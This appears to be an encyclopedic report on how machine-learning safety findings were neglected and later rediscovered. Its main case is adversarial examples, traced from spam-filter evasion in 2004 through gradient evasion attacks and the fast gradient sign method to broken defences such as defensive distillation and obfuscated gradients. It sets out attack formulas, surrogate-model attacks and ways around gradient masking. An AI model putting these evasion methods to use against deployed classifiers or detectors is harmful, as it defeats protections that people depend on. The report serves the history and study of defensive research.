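# Neglect and independent rediscovery of earlier results in machine learning safety research

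## What counts as neglect and rediscovery

In machine learning, programs get their behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes down. Safety research in the field studies how trained systems fail, who can make them fail, and how people could find out in time. In some cases, one group published a safety finding, few people took it up, and another group arrived at it again years later. In 2004, for instance, computer scientists were studying how spammers altered their messages to get past trained filters. About a decade later, other researchers found the same weakness in deep neural networks, the many-layered systems behind most of today's AI, and a large new field grew up around it.

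When a paper reports a finding similar to an earlier one without citing it, the researchers may have neglected the earlier work. They may also have known about it and judged it irrelevant, or the two findings may be less alike than their summaries. This report is about how often researchers actually lost track of a safety finding and had to rediscover it, why that happened, and what difference it made.

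A finding counts as relevant to safety if it helps people judge whether a trained system will do what they want. This covers attacks on trained systems, tests of defences against those attacks, methods for interpreting a network's internal workings, and ways a system can do well on its stated goal while missing the intended one. It also covers fairness, because a score that misjudges one group of applicants more often than another does harm even without an attacker. Educational testers worked on this problem long before computer scientists did.

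### Scores, gradients and representations

A *classifier* is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and not spam. A simple spam filter counts how often each word occurs in a message, multiplies each count by a number called a weight, and adds up the results to get the message's *score*. It blocks any message whose score exceeds a threshold. During training, the program works through messages that people have already labelled and adjusts the weights until most of the scores fall on the right side of the threshold. Suppose "prize" has a weight of 2, "meeting" has a weight of −1.5, and the threshold is 3. A message with "prize" in it twice scores 4, so the filter blocks it. If the sender adds "meeting" once, the score drops to 2.5 and the message gets through.

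The *gradient* of the score is a list of numbers, one for each input, giving how fast the score changes as that input changes. For the simple filter, it is the list of weights. In a deep network, the input passes through many layers of arithmetic, so the gradient differs from one input to the next and takes more work to compute. The gradient can be used to choose small alterations to the input that change the score. Training uses a different gradient, that of the network's error with respect to its weights, to determine which way to nudge each weight. *Back-propagation*, the standard procedure for computing this gradient, applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the output backwards.

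Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into another list, which is the network's *representation* of the input at that layer. The numbers come from training, and no engineer decides what each one stands for. A good deal of safety research involves trying to interpret them.

### Four things that look alike

A *rediscovery* is a finding that matches an earlier published one in substance but was made without knowledge of it. In 1907 the mathematician Andrei Markov studied an urn from which one draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Eggenberger and Pólya reinvented the scheme in 1923, and most people now know it as Pólya's urn. Unpublished results do not count as neglected, because other researchers could not have read them. This excludes many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries, which remained unknown after his death and which other scientists made again, as the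 blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts.

In *parallel discovery*, separate groups make the same finding at about the same time. For example, Newton and Leibniz each developed the calculus before there was an established literature on it that either could have overlooked.

*Renaming* is work on a known idea under a new term, so that searches for one term miss work that uses the other. In 1976 Derek Price knowingly used Herbert Simon's 1955 model of word frequencies to explain why a few scientific papers receive most of the citations, and proposed calling the process "cumulative advantage". Barabási and Albert rediscovered the model in 1999 and called it "preferential attachment", so the same idea was first renamed and then rediscovered.

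An *unused lesson* is a result that later authors know or even cite but do not act on. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Merton (1963) complained of one in the study of science itself. For generations, historians and biographers had recorded independent discoveries and the quarrels over who came first, and in 1922 Ogburn and Thomas had listed some 150 cases, but hardly anyone had studied them systematically. Merton attributed this to embarrassment, because scientists prize both originality and modesty and so would rather not look closely at fights over priority. His explanation is hard to test.

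These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Better search tools help researchers find earlier work that used different terms, but they don't help when researchers have already read about a lesson and don't apply it.

### How common repeated discovery is

Merton used the same word, "multiples", for simultaneous discoveries and for repeats that came decades later. In 1961 he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples. If that were true, losing a paper would rarely matter much, because someone else would eventually find the result.

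The measurements do not support this for ordinary papers. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several estimates of how often researchers are beaten to a result. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% reported that someone had already published the result of their current project. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, this would happen to roughly 2.5% of projects. A study of structural biology between 1999 and 2017, a field in which teams deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database before publication, found a rate of 2.9%. For American patents the rate is about 0.02%. Clancy also calculates how likely an idea is to remain unpublished if a researcher drops it. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is *q* each year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is (1 − *q*)<sup>20</sup>, which is 67% when *q* is 2% and 54%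 when *q* is 3%.

That calculation assumes a constant rate and treats all ideas alike, and Clancy notes both problems. Big ideas seem to attract more independent discoverers than small ones. The estimate still makes Merton's strong claim look doubtful. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) also reports critics' objection that some celebrated cases, on close inspection, fit the label less well than others.

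In some corners of science, though, repetition is thick on the ground. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Re-inventing Willis*, traced a family of statistical models, most of them devised to explain *power laws*. In a power law the number of items of size *n* falls off as *n*<sup>−γ</sup>, so that small items are common and a few are enormous. Their tally looks like this:

| Idea | First to describe it | Later arrivals |
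|---|---|---|
| Branching process (the growth and extinction of family lines) | Bienaymé and Cournot, 1845–47 | Six sets of people between 1873 and 1947 |
| Power law of word frequencies | Estoup, before 1916 | Condon, 1928; Zipf, 1935 |
| Urn model | Markov, 1907 | Eggenberger and Pólya, 1923 |
| Yule's process (species per genus) | Yule, 1925 | Fermi, 1949; Huberman and Adamic, 1999 |
| Random graph | Flory, 1941 | Erdős and Rényi, 1960 |
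| Champernowne's process (incomes) | Champernowne, 1953 | Levy and Solomon, 1996 |
| Simon's process (word frequencies) | Simon, 1955 | Günter and colleagues, 1992; Barabási and Albert, 1999 |
| Power law of citations | Price, 1965 | Silagadze, 1997; Redner, 1998 |

Simkin and Roychowdhury remark that almost everything in the list seems to have had two rediscoveries. That holds for five of the eight rows; the other three have one. The list also cannot show how often rediscovery happens, because they looked where they knew repetition had occurred. It does show that able people can reinvent a published model many times, even decades after its publication. Many of them worked in different sciences. Those who later rediscovered the branching process include people studying family names, genes, electron multipliers, polymers and nuclear chain reactions.

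### Is the later result the same in substance?

The same work contains a good example of how hard this can be to settle. Yule wanted to explain why most biological genera have few species and a handful have very many. In his model, each species produces new species of its genus at a rate *s*, and each genus produces new genera at a rate *g*. Simon wanted to explain how often different words appear in a book. In his model, the next word is new with probability α; otherwise it repeats an old word, chosen in proportion to how often it has already appeared.

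Both models produce a power law. Simon's has the exponent

γ = 1 + 1/(1 − α).

Now change one detail of Yule's model, so that new genera arise in proportion to the number of species instead of the number of genera. The exponent becomes 2 + *g*/*s*. Treat a genus as a distinct word and a species as one occurrence of it, so that α = *g*/(*s* + *g*), and Simon's formula also gives 2 + *g*/*s*. The two models are then the same model. But Yule's original version has the exponent 1 + *g*/*s*, which can take any value above 1, and the data on genera called for about 1.5. Simon's model with a fixed α always gives more than 2, so in that form it cannot account for the very data that Yule set out to explain. (Simon also solved a version in which α shrinks as the book grows, and that one does recover Yule's result.)

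Simkin and Roychowdhury count a rediscovery only when someone reaches the same result by the same route, so their table does not list Simon as a rediscoverer of Yule. Their introduction is looser and treats Yule's process, Simon's model and preferential attachment as names for one thing. Both usages are defensible. The lesson for machine learning is to write the earlier and later results in common notation where possible, then check whether their differences would have mattered to someone trying to use the earlier one.

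Automatic methods are of limited help. One that Clancy describes treats two papers as twins if later authors repeatedly cite them together in the same brackets, which draws on the judgement of people in the field. It found 10,927 pairs in a large database of biomedical papers, but it needs at least five citations to each paper, so it will tend to miss papers that nobody noticed. Another method looks for new technical words that several papers introduce in the same year, but it fails when the same idea appears under different names.

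### Did the later authors know the earlier work?

The best evidence of whether researchers knew about an earlier paper is their own statement, and the next best is their reference list. A citation proves only that they knew the paper existed, and its absence is much weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks. Merton described one reason in a 1988 essay and called it "obliteration by incorporation". An idea can become so widely known that people use it without citing anyone, and their colleagues know the source anyway.

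Physics papers often mention a discovery without citing the paper that introduced it. In *Hidden citations obscure true impact in science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024) searched the full text of physics papers for phrases that unmistakably refer to a particular discovery, and counted how often those phrases appeared without a citation to the founding paper. Across 343 topics, these uncited mentions were about as common as explicit citations, with an average ratio of 0.98 to 1 for each founding paper. Meng and colleagues call this figure provisional because their method works on topics rather than single papers. For the 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation, the ratio was 8.8 to 1.

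These results are famous, however, and a paper can credit them without a citation only by using their well-known names. If a paper neither cites an earlier result nor uses its name, obliteration by incorporation is a poor explanation, and ignorance of the result becomes more likely, though not certain. Eiseley (1965) argued that Charles Darwin had read the naturalist Edward Blyth on natural selection, although Darwin cited Blyth freely on other subjects and never on that one. Eiseley's evidence was a private notebook that refers to Blyth's 1837 article. This is one scholar's argument, and such notebooks rarely turn up for machine learning papers. When neither the references nor the authors' own words settle whether they knew of the earlier result, the question should be left open.

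There is also little reason to suspect by default that researchers who repeat an earlier result knew of it. Merton observed that few scientists stay calm on learning that their best work is "only" a rediscovery, which suggests that most of them were unaware of the earlier work.

### What did the delay cost?

Merton gave good reasons to doubt that rediscovery is wasted labour, calling repeated discoveries "redundant, but not necessarily superfluous". On a hard problem, several independent attempts raise the chance that anyone solves it. A second discovery also helps to confirm the result and makes it more likely that people will hear about it. Merton described rediscovery as resending a signal that had been lost in noise.

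Neglecting an earlier result does harm mostly through what people did, or failed to do, before it was rediscovered. Sometimes a person affected can describe that harm. Clancy retells the story of the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might have known how to solve it. When contact between American and Soviet mathematicians resumed around 1990, he learned that the Soviets had done a lot of work on such problems. In machine learning, comparable evidence would be a defence that engineers trusted although an older result showed why it would fail, or a series of experiments that repeated a known mistake. Any estimate of the harm requires guessing what people would have done if they had read the older paper. They might have had no computers fast enough to apply it, or no systems that needed it yet.

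### The trouble with hindsight

A reader who already knows the later result knows which sentence of the old paper to look for. That sentence may have been a passing remark that its author never tested or built on, and the modern reader makes it more general without noticing. *The Missing Interdiscipline* (Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog) gives back-propagation as an example of how different things looked at the time. Today it seems a simple application of the centuries-old chain rule, yet the field apparently took decades to appreciate what it could do for neural networks. It would be wrong to say that everyone who knew calculus had neglected back-propagation.

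The people who write these histories also introduce bias. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog surveyed more than forty works on the history of machine learning and found that the popular ones, mostly by practitioners, give too much space to events close to their authors. Someone whose paper went unread has a strong incentive to see its ideas in other people's later work.

Hindsight can also make old work look worse than it was. A modern review described Yule's analysis as "considerably more involved" than its own, supposedly because the theory Yule needed did not exist yet. Simkin and Roychowdhury set out Yule's derivation and found it simpler than the review's.

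We can partly guard against hindsight by asking what a competent reader could have learned from the old paper in the year it came out. This means checking whether the author presented the result as a finding, supported it, and said what followed from it. Selection bias is harder to correct, because neglected results come to light mainly when somebody finds them again. If Clancy's estimate is roughly right, many lost results are not rediscovered for more than twenty years.

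## Adversarial examples before and after 2013

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model get it wrong. Computer scientists began working out the mathematics of adversarial examples in 2004, and spammers had been making them for years before 2013. Many researchers nevertheless date the subject from December 2013, when a group at Google and three other institutions found that an almost invisible change to a photograph could make a deep network label it an ostrich.

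### Getting spam past a linear filter

A slightly larger version of the earlier spam filter has weights of 2 for "free", 1.5 for "winner", −1 for "meeting" and −1.5 for "regards". Every message starts at −1.5, and the filter blocks any message that ends up above zero. A message containing "free" and "winner" scores 2 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 2.0, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "regards", the score drops to 2.0 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged. A filter like this is *linear*, meaning that the score is a weighted sum and each word has the same effect whatever else the message contains.

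In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter. Each change to a message has a cost, and the spammer makes changes only when the gain from getting the message through exceeds their total cost. The "minimum cost camouflage" is the lowest-cost altered version of a message that the filter will accept. In the toy example, if the spammer can only add words, it is the message with both "meeting" and "regards", because neither word is enough alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that finding the camouflage exactly is computationally hard in general, and gave an algorithm that approximates it to any desired accuracy. They then built a filter designed to detect camouflaged spam, which could do far better than a standard filter in their experiments.

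Their spammer knows every weight in the filter, unlike real spammers. A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much spam a less informed attacker could get through. They trained two kinds of linear filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already used that trick so much. Words that were common in news stories or Usenet posts but rare in spam worked much better, and adding 150 or fewer of them got half of the blocked spam past either filter.

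An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30 words to get past the filter. The attacker edited a message until it sat right at the filter's boundary, where adding one good word would get it through, and then tried words one at a time. Lowd and Meek also noticed that the more accurate of their two filters had the larger negative weights, which help an attacker more if the attacker can find them. Their best remedy was to retrain the filter often.

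### The hope placed in nonlinear classifiers

According to Biggio and Roli's history of the field, *Wild Patterns* (2017), Barreno and colleagues asked a broader question in 2006: whether machine learning is safe to use against an opponent. They separated attacks that corrupt the training data (now usually called *poisoning*) from attacks that only alter the inputs to a finished classifier (*evasion*). Biggio and Roli add that by 2010 several groups had tried spreading a linear filter's weight more evenly over many words, so that the spammer would have to change more of them. If every good word in the toy filter subtracted only 0.3, the spammer would need seven of them.

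Others hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist evasion altogether. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov published a detector for malicious PDF files that used a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can. Its RBF kernel scored a file by its similarity to particular training files, which allowed a curved boundary. The most aggressive attack they could think of got 0.025% of malicious files past the detector. They said they had no rigorous explanation, but guessed that the protection came from the classifier's nonlinear transformation, which would be hard to invert.

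Biggio and Roli argue that the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure showed little about how a better attack would perform. A nonlinear classifier has no single list of weights for an attacker to use, but near any given input its gradient serves the same purpose.

Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues turned this into an algorithm in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which they presented in Prague in September 2013. The attack starts from a malicious file, computes the gradient of the classifier's score and takes a small step in the direction that lowers it. If the altered file is further from the original than the attacker allows, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. It repeats these steps until the score stops falling.

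Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs, using classifiers that relied on counts of about 100 keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing one may corrupt the file. Linear SVMs almost always failed after five to ten additions. SVMs with an RBF kernel were harder to evade, but the attack succeeded against them too. Neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much harder to evade at first. Their scores are nearly flat away from the decision boundary, so for many files the gradient gave the algorithm no direction. Biggio and colleagues solved this by adding a "mimicry" term that also moves each file towards known harmless ones.

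They also tested an attacker who can't see inside the target classifier. This attacker collects 100 files, records the target's label for each, trains a *surrogate* classifier on the labelled files and attacks the surrogate. Without mimicry, the resulting files got past the target only slightly less often than files designed with full knowledge of it.

Later summaries simplify the 2013 paper, including one by two of its authors. The paper's digit demonstration, which made the classifier label a 3 as a 7, used a linear SVM, and its nonlinear results were all on PDFs. Biggio and Roli, however, write that it contained the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits "against nonlinear learning algorithms". The error doesn't affect the main claim. Using a gradient this way was also not wholly new, and Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that a technique Golland published in 2002 had inspired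 them.

### Changes too small to see

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) investigated what the units of a deep network represent and how stable its outputs are. They were not considering attackers. For an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that makes the network assign *l* to *x* + *r* while keeping every pixel within its legal range. This is the same problem as Dalvi and colleagues' minimum cost camouflage, with a different measure of cost.

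According to Biggio and Roli, the group expected to see substantial changes to the background or the object. Instead, for every image they tried, they found an altered version that people could hardly tell from the original. The average distortion over 64 photographs was about 0.0065, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise is far less harmful. When the group added so much of it to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Designed changes about a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero.

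Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs are extremely rare but lie close to almost every ordinary input, just as there are rational numbers close to every real number. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation that starts from linear models, the kind used in spam filters.

A linear classifier for images of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, each change raises the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but together they raise it by 1. If the directions were random, most of the shifts would cancel and the total would typically be around 0.01. In general, changing each of *n* inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by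 ε*mn*, where *m* is the average weight size, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays the same. This lets an image attacker move the score with thousands of tiny changes, whereas the spammer in the toy example moved it by 2.5 with two large ones.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail for the same reason. Engineers build them largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. If that is right, one step along the gradient should be enough, and they proposed the *fast gradient sign method*, which changes the input by

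η = ε · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub> *J*),

where *J* is the network's error on the input *x*. The method looks only at whether raising each pixel would raise or lower the error, and moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the harmful direction. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the brightness range, it produced an error rate of 99.9% in a simple linear-style classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network.

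The arithmetic behind the linear explanation is beyond dispute for linear classifiers, but the explanation is less secure for deep networks. Many deep networks are linear within small regions and bend where the regions meet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted how many of these regions a path through the input space crosses. It found that an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, although the linear explanation implies that they would lie in the same one. The path between them also crossed more regions than a path in a random direction.

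Goodfellow and colleagues reported that networks built on RBF units resist adversarial examples. Šrndić and Laskov had earlier believed much the same about their RBF classifier for PDFs, and the gradient attack had shown them to be wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues' claim differed in that it was about confidence. Their RBF network got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but with an average confidence of just 1.2%. However, these figures came from a one-step attack whose rationale is that the target is nearly linear, and the PDF result was a good reason to try a stronger attack before calling a nonlinear model resistant.

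### The attack as a formula

Biggio and Roli write evasion as an optimisation problem that covers spam, PDFs and photographs alike. Let *x* be the original input, *x*′ the altered one, *k* the true class, and *f*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*′) the classifier's score for class *l*. The attacker chooses *x*′ to

maximise max<sub>*l*≠*k*</sub> *f*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*′) − *f*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*′)

subject to *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*<sub>max</sub> and *x*<sub>lb</sub> ≤ *x*′ ≤ *x*<sub>ub</sub>.

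The attacker maximises the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong class beats the true one. The function *d* measures the distance between the two inputs, and *d*<sub>max</sub> is the largest distance the attacker is allowed. The lower and upper bounds keep the input valid, for instance by holding a pixel between 0 and 255 or by stopping a keyword count in a PDF from falling below its original value. The choice of distance measure determines whether an attack tends to make large changes to a few features, as in spam, or slight changes to all of them.

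Szegedy and colleagues had set the problem up the other way round, fixing the wrong label and minimising the distance. A spammer allowed to add up to ten good words would add all ten under Biggio and Roli's rule, but only as many as it took to pass the filter under Szegedy and colleagues'. Looking for the smallest change makes sense when studying how stable a network is. A real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary, where a slight adjustment to the threshold would undo the attack.

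Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred between networks far more often when the distortion was larger than the minimum. They made adversarial digits for one network and tested them on another of the same design, trained on separate data. At the minimum distortion, only 5.9% fooled the second network. When the group increased the size of the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, 43% did, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Biggio and Roli call the belief that adversarial examples should be minimal the main misconception about them, and they connect it with defences that later failed against more confident attacks.

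### What came back after 2014

Biggio and Roli argue, more convincingly in some cases than in others, that deep-learning researchers independently rediscovered much of what people in computer security already knew. Their examples include surrogate classifiers and attacks that repeatedly follow a gradient and project back into the permitted region. They also say that their 2013 experiments were the first to show adversarial examples transferring from one model to another. Finally, they see little difference between Dalvi and colleagues' retraining on simulated attacks in 2004 and the "adversarial training" that Szegedy's and Goodfellow's groups proposed for deep networks.

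The projected-gradient attack is the closest match. Biggio and Roli cite *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) as the case of rediscovery, and the 2013 algorithm already contains the essential loop of stepping and projecting. It is unclear whether Madry and colleagues knew of that algorithm.

The evidence goes against Biggio and Roli's view that the use of surrogate models was a rediscovery. They point to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), in which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained substitute models and used them to attack classifiers that they had hosted on commercial services. After 800 queries, 96.19% of their attacks succeeded on Amazon's service and 88.94% on Google's. Surrogates also helped to break defensive distillation, a protection that had looked strong. But *The Limitations of Deep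 Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which several of the same people had written a few months earlier, describes Biggio's framework for securing classifiers in its related-work section. It also notes that one kind of attack depends on the size and quality of the surrogate dataset that the adversary collects. They evidently knew the idea, and extended it with a way to generate the training data artificially, so that the attacker no longer had to collect much of it.

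Later experiments showed transfer in a wider range of settings. The surrogates in the earlier 2013 experiments were the same type of classifier as the target, trained on different data, and Biggio and Roli limit their claim to that setting. Three months later, Szegedy and colleagues showed transfer between networks with different numbers of layers. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the result to different types of model, and reported that deep networks and logistic regression could both serve as substitutes for every type tested except decision trees. By then, deep-learning researchers commonly credited the discovery of transfer to their own field. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), for example, cites Szegedy's, Goodfellow's and Papernot's groups for it.

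Szegedy and colleagues cite thirteen works, none of them from the research on adversarial learning that began in 2004. The closest technique they mention is hard-negative mining, which retrains vision systems on difficult examples. Goodfellow and colleagues, writing in December 2014, cite none of the security work either, although the 2013 gradient attack had been in print for over a year. Authors closer to computer security did cite the attack. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017) cites both it and Barreno's 2006 paper, and *When Not to Classify* (2017) credits it alongside the work on deep networks.

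Differences in terminology only partly explain why the earlier work was overlooked. Security researchers mostly spoke of "evasion", and "adversarial example" was Szegedy and colleagues' term. Yet Dalvi's paper and a 2005 paper by Lowd and Meek both had "adversarial" in their titles, and the neural-network conference NIPS hosted a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments in 2007. A search for "adversarial" would have led Szegedy and colleagues to the earlier literature. Availability may have played some part, because the 2013 attack paper was absent until August 2017 from the preprint server where deep-learning researchers post their work.

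### Parallel discovery or neglect?

Biggio and Roli call the 2013 findings a "parallel discovery", made from different starting points, and note that Goodfellow gives the same account in a popular talk. They don't use the word "neglect", and it would be wrong for the gradient attack itself. Szegedy and colleagues' preprint appeared three months after the Prague conference in September. It would be unreasonable to expect them to have read the work presented there, and their experiments on deep networks must have been well under way by then.

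Szegedy and colleagues were justified in being surprised that a change too small to see could alter how the best image classifiers of the day labelled an image, because nothing in the older spam papers suggested it. Those papers were available, and a careful reader in 2013 could have learned from them that a few well-chosen changes can defeat a linear classifier and that a designer should test against an opponent who optimises. But spammers did not need to hide their changes. Adding thirty words to a message plainly alters it, and the message still serves the spammer as long as it sells the product.

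The case for neglect is stronger for the weakness of linear classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues' tables included simple linear models that small changes also fooled, but the discussion that followed attributed the problem to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues complained in 2014 that people were treating it as a flaw of deep networks when linear classifiers had it too. Security researchers had been publishing on the weakness of linear classifiers for ten years. Deep-learning researchers might have dropped the nonlinear explanation sooner if they had known this, though the delay was only about a year. The argument that many tiny changes add up in high dimensions is not on Biggio and Roli's list of rediscoveries, and it seems to have been new.

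The computer scientist David Evans traced the problem back much further than any of these authors. In a keynote talk, Evans (2018) called adversarial examples a core problem of information security "for thousands of years" and promised to revisit that field's long-forgotten lessons. Almost any research on deception has a predecessor when the problem is defined this broadly, so the claim is of little use for deciding who overlooked whose work.

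### Who gets the credit

*Wild Patterns* includes a timeline that shows the security work beside the work on deep networks, with dashed lines joining related findings. Biggio and Roli thank Goodfellow in their acknowledgements for his feedback on it. The timeline dates papers by their peer-reviewed publication, so it puts Szegedy and colleagues in 2014 and makes the gap between the two groups look longer than the actual three months.

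Most surveys of attacks on deep learning begin with Szegedy and colleagues, and many correctly state what that group did first. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) credits them with the first adversarial examples "against deep neural networks", and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) with the first attack on deep image classifiers. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also limits the claim to images and deep models. The networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked had a single hidden layer and classified PDFs, so these qualified claims are fair to them. Other sources omit the qualification. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) says that Szegedy and colleagues "noticed the existence of adversarial examples". An online notebook, *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018, last updated in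 July 2025), refers to "the first paper on the subject" and puts the paper by Szegedy and colleagues at the top of its reading list.

Awards have followed the same pattern. In 2024 the deep-learning conference ICLR made *Intriguing properties of neural networks* the runner-up for its first test-of-time award (AIhub, *Congratulations to the ICLR2024 test of time and outstanding paper award winners*, 2024). According to ICLR's citation, the idea "helped spawn the area of adversarial attacks". The committee considered only papers from ICLR's 2013 and 2014 conferences (ICLR, 2024). In 2022 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had received the equivalent award from another conference, ICML, for a 2012 ICML paper on poisoning the training data of SVMs (AIhub, *ICML2022 Test of Time award announced*, 2022). The evasion paper had appeared at a third conference, ECML PKDD.

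## Defences tested against weak attacks

The PDF detector of 2013 looked safe because its designers had tried only attacks suited to a simpler kind of classifier. Researchers kept making this mistake for more than a decade, first with images and then with language models. A defence can stop every attack in its test and still fail against one designed for it. In an *adaptive attack*, the tester uses knowledge of how the defence works to design such an attack. Testing defences this way was a rule in computer security long before machine learning existed, and several of the people who neglected the rule knew it well.

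### Assuming that the attacker knows

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. An army can change a key quickly, but it can't easily replace a cipher system after the enemy captures a copy. Security engineers adopted the principle and test a system against an opponent who has studied it.

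Machine learning developers usually test a classifier by setting some of their data aside, training on the rest, and counting the errors on the part they set aside. This estimates how often the classifier will fail if future inputs resemble past ones. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which had already come out in a journal in April 2014, pointed out that an intelligent attacker deliberately makes future inputs differ from past ones. They proposed that designers write down what the attacker wants, what she knows about the system and which data she can alter, then work out her best attack and run it before the system goes into use. They also proposed that designers assume they can keep very little secret. Much of this generalised earlier work in which people had simulated attacks on one application at a time.

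Biggio and Roli add that testing at a single attack strength is not enough. They recommend plotting accuracy as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes, because the classifier that is most accurate on ordinary inputs may lose accuracy fastest.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known early failure concerns a defence that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed for image classifiers. The last layer of such a network gives each class *i* a score *z*<sub>*i*</sub>, and a function called the *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

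*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*j*</sub>/*T*).

The number *T*, the "temperature", is normally 1. In defensive distillation, the designer trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A second network learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. The designer then sets *T* back to 1 and puts the second network into use. The hope was that these softer labels would stop the network from fitting its training data too closely and so leave fewer blind spots. In Papernot and colleagues' test, the success rate of an existing attack fell from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed this to a 10<sup>30</sup>-fold reduction in the gradients that the attack relied on.

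The gradients shrink because the network's scores grow, which has little to do with safety. The second network learns with its scores divided by a temperature of 100, so it learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. Suppose an ordinary network scores two classes 2 points apart. The likelier class then has a probability of 0.88, and the slope of that probability is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.1 per point. If the distilled network scores them 200 points apart, the probability differs from 1 by about 10<sup>−87</sup> and the slope is equally tiny, so a computer will usually round it to zero. An attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to move in, even if the boundary between the classes hasn't moved. But dividing every score by 100 never changes which one is largest, so an attacker who knows about the temperature can divide the scores by it and get a usable gradient.

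Carlini and Wagner (2016) did essentially this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, with two other small changes to the attack. On handwritten digits, the original attack succeeded against the distilled network 0.45% of the time and the modified one 96.4%. The modified attack succeeded less often, 86% of the time, against an undefended network, so distillation had added no protection. That same month, July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that their defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method, another attack not designed to defeat distillation. In August, Carlini and Wagner (2016) presented three stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that succeeded every time, with or without distillation. By May 2017, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that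 attackers could evade the original defence and offered a revised version.

Papernot's group did not use this lesson, although they already knew Biggio's framework for securing classifiers. They told Carlini and Wagner that they had altered their attack somewhat before using it on distilled networks, which went part of the way towards an adaptive test. Papernot later joined Carlini, Athalye and others in writing *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which gives guidelines for testing defences.

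### Hidden gradients

Other defences failed as distillation had. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten of the methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples, which came from seven recent papers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven owed their apparent strength to hidden gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the other partly.

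A defence can hide the gradient by adding a processing step with no useful slope. "Thermometer encoding", for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, as does every other value from just above 0.6 up to 0.7. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the encoding the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can get round this by replacing the encoding with a smooth approximation, only when computing the gradient.

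Other defences resize the image at random or switch off random parts of the network, which makes the gradient point in a different direction each time. Averaging over many random draws recovers the general direction. A third group passes the image through a long chain of computations before classifying it, which makes the gradient extremely small or extremely large. Here too, an attacker can often use an approximation instead. In each case, altered images that fool the network still exist, and the defence has only made them harder to find by one method.

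Athalye and colleagues listed five symptoms of a hidden gradient:

- an attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many;
- an attacker who can't see inside the network does better than one who can;
- an attack fails on some images even with no limit on the changes;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none;
- allowing larger changes doesn't help the attacker.

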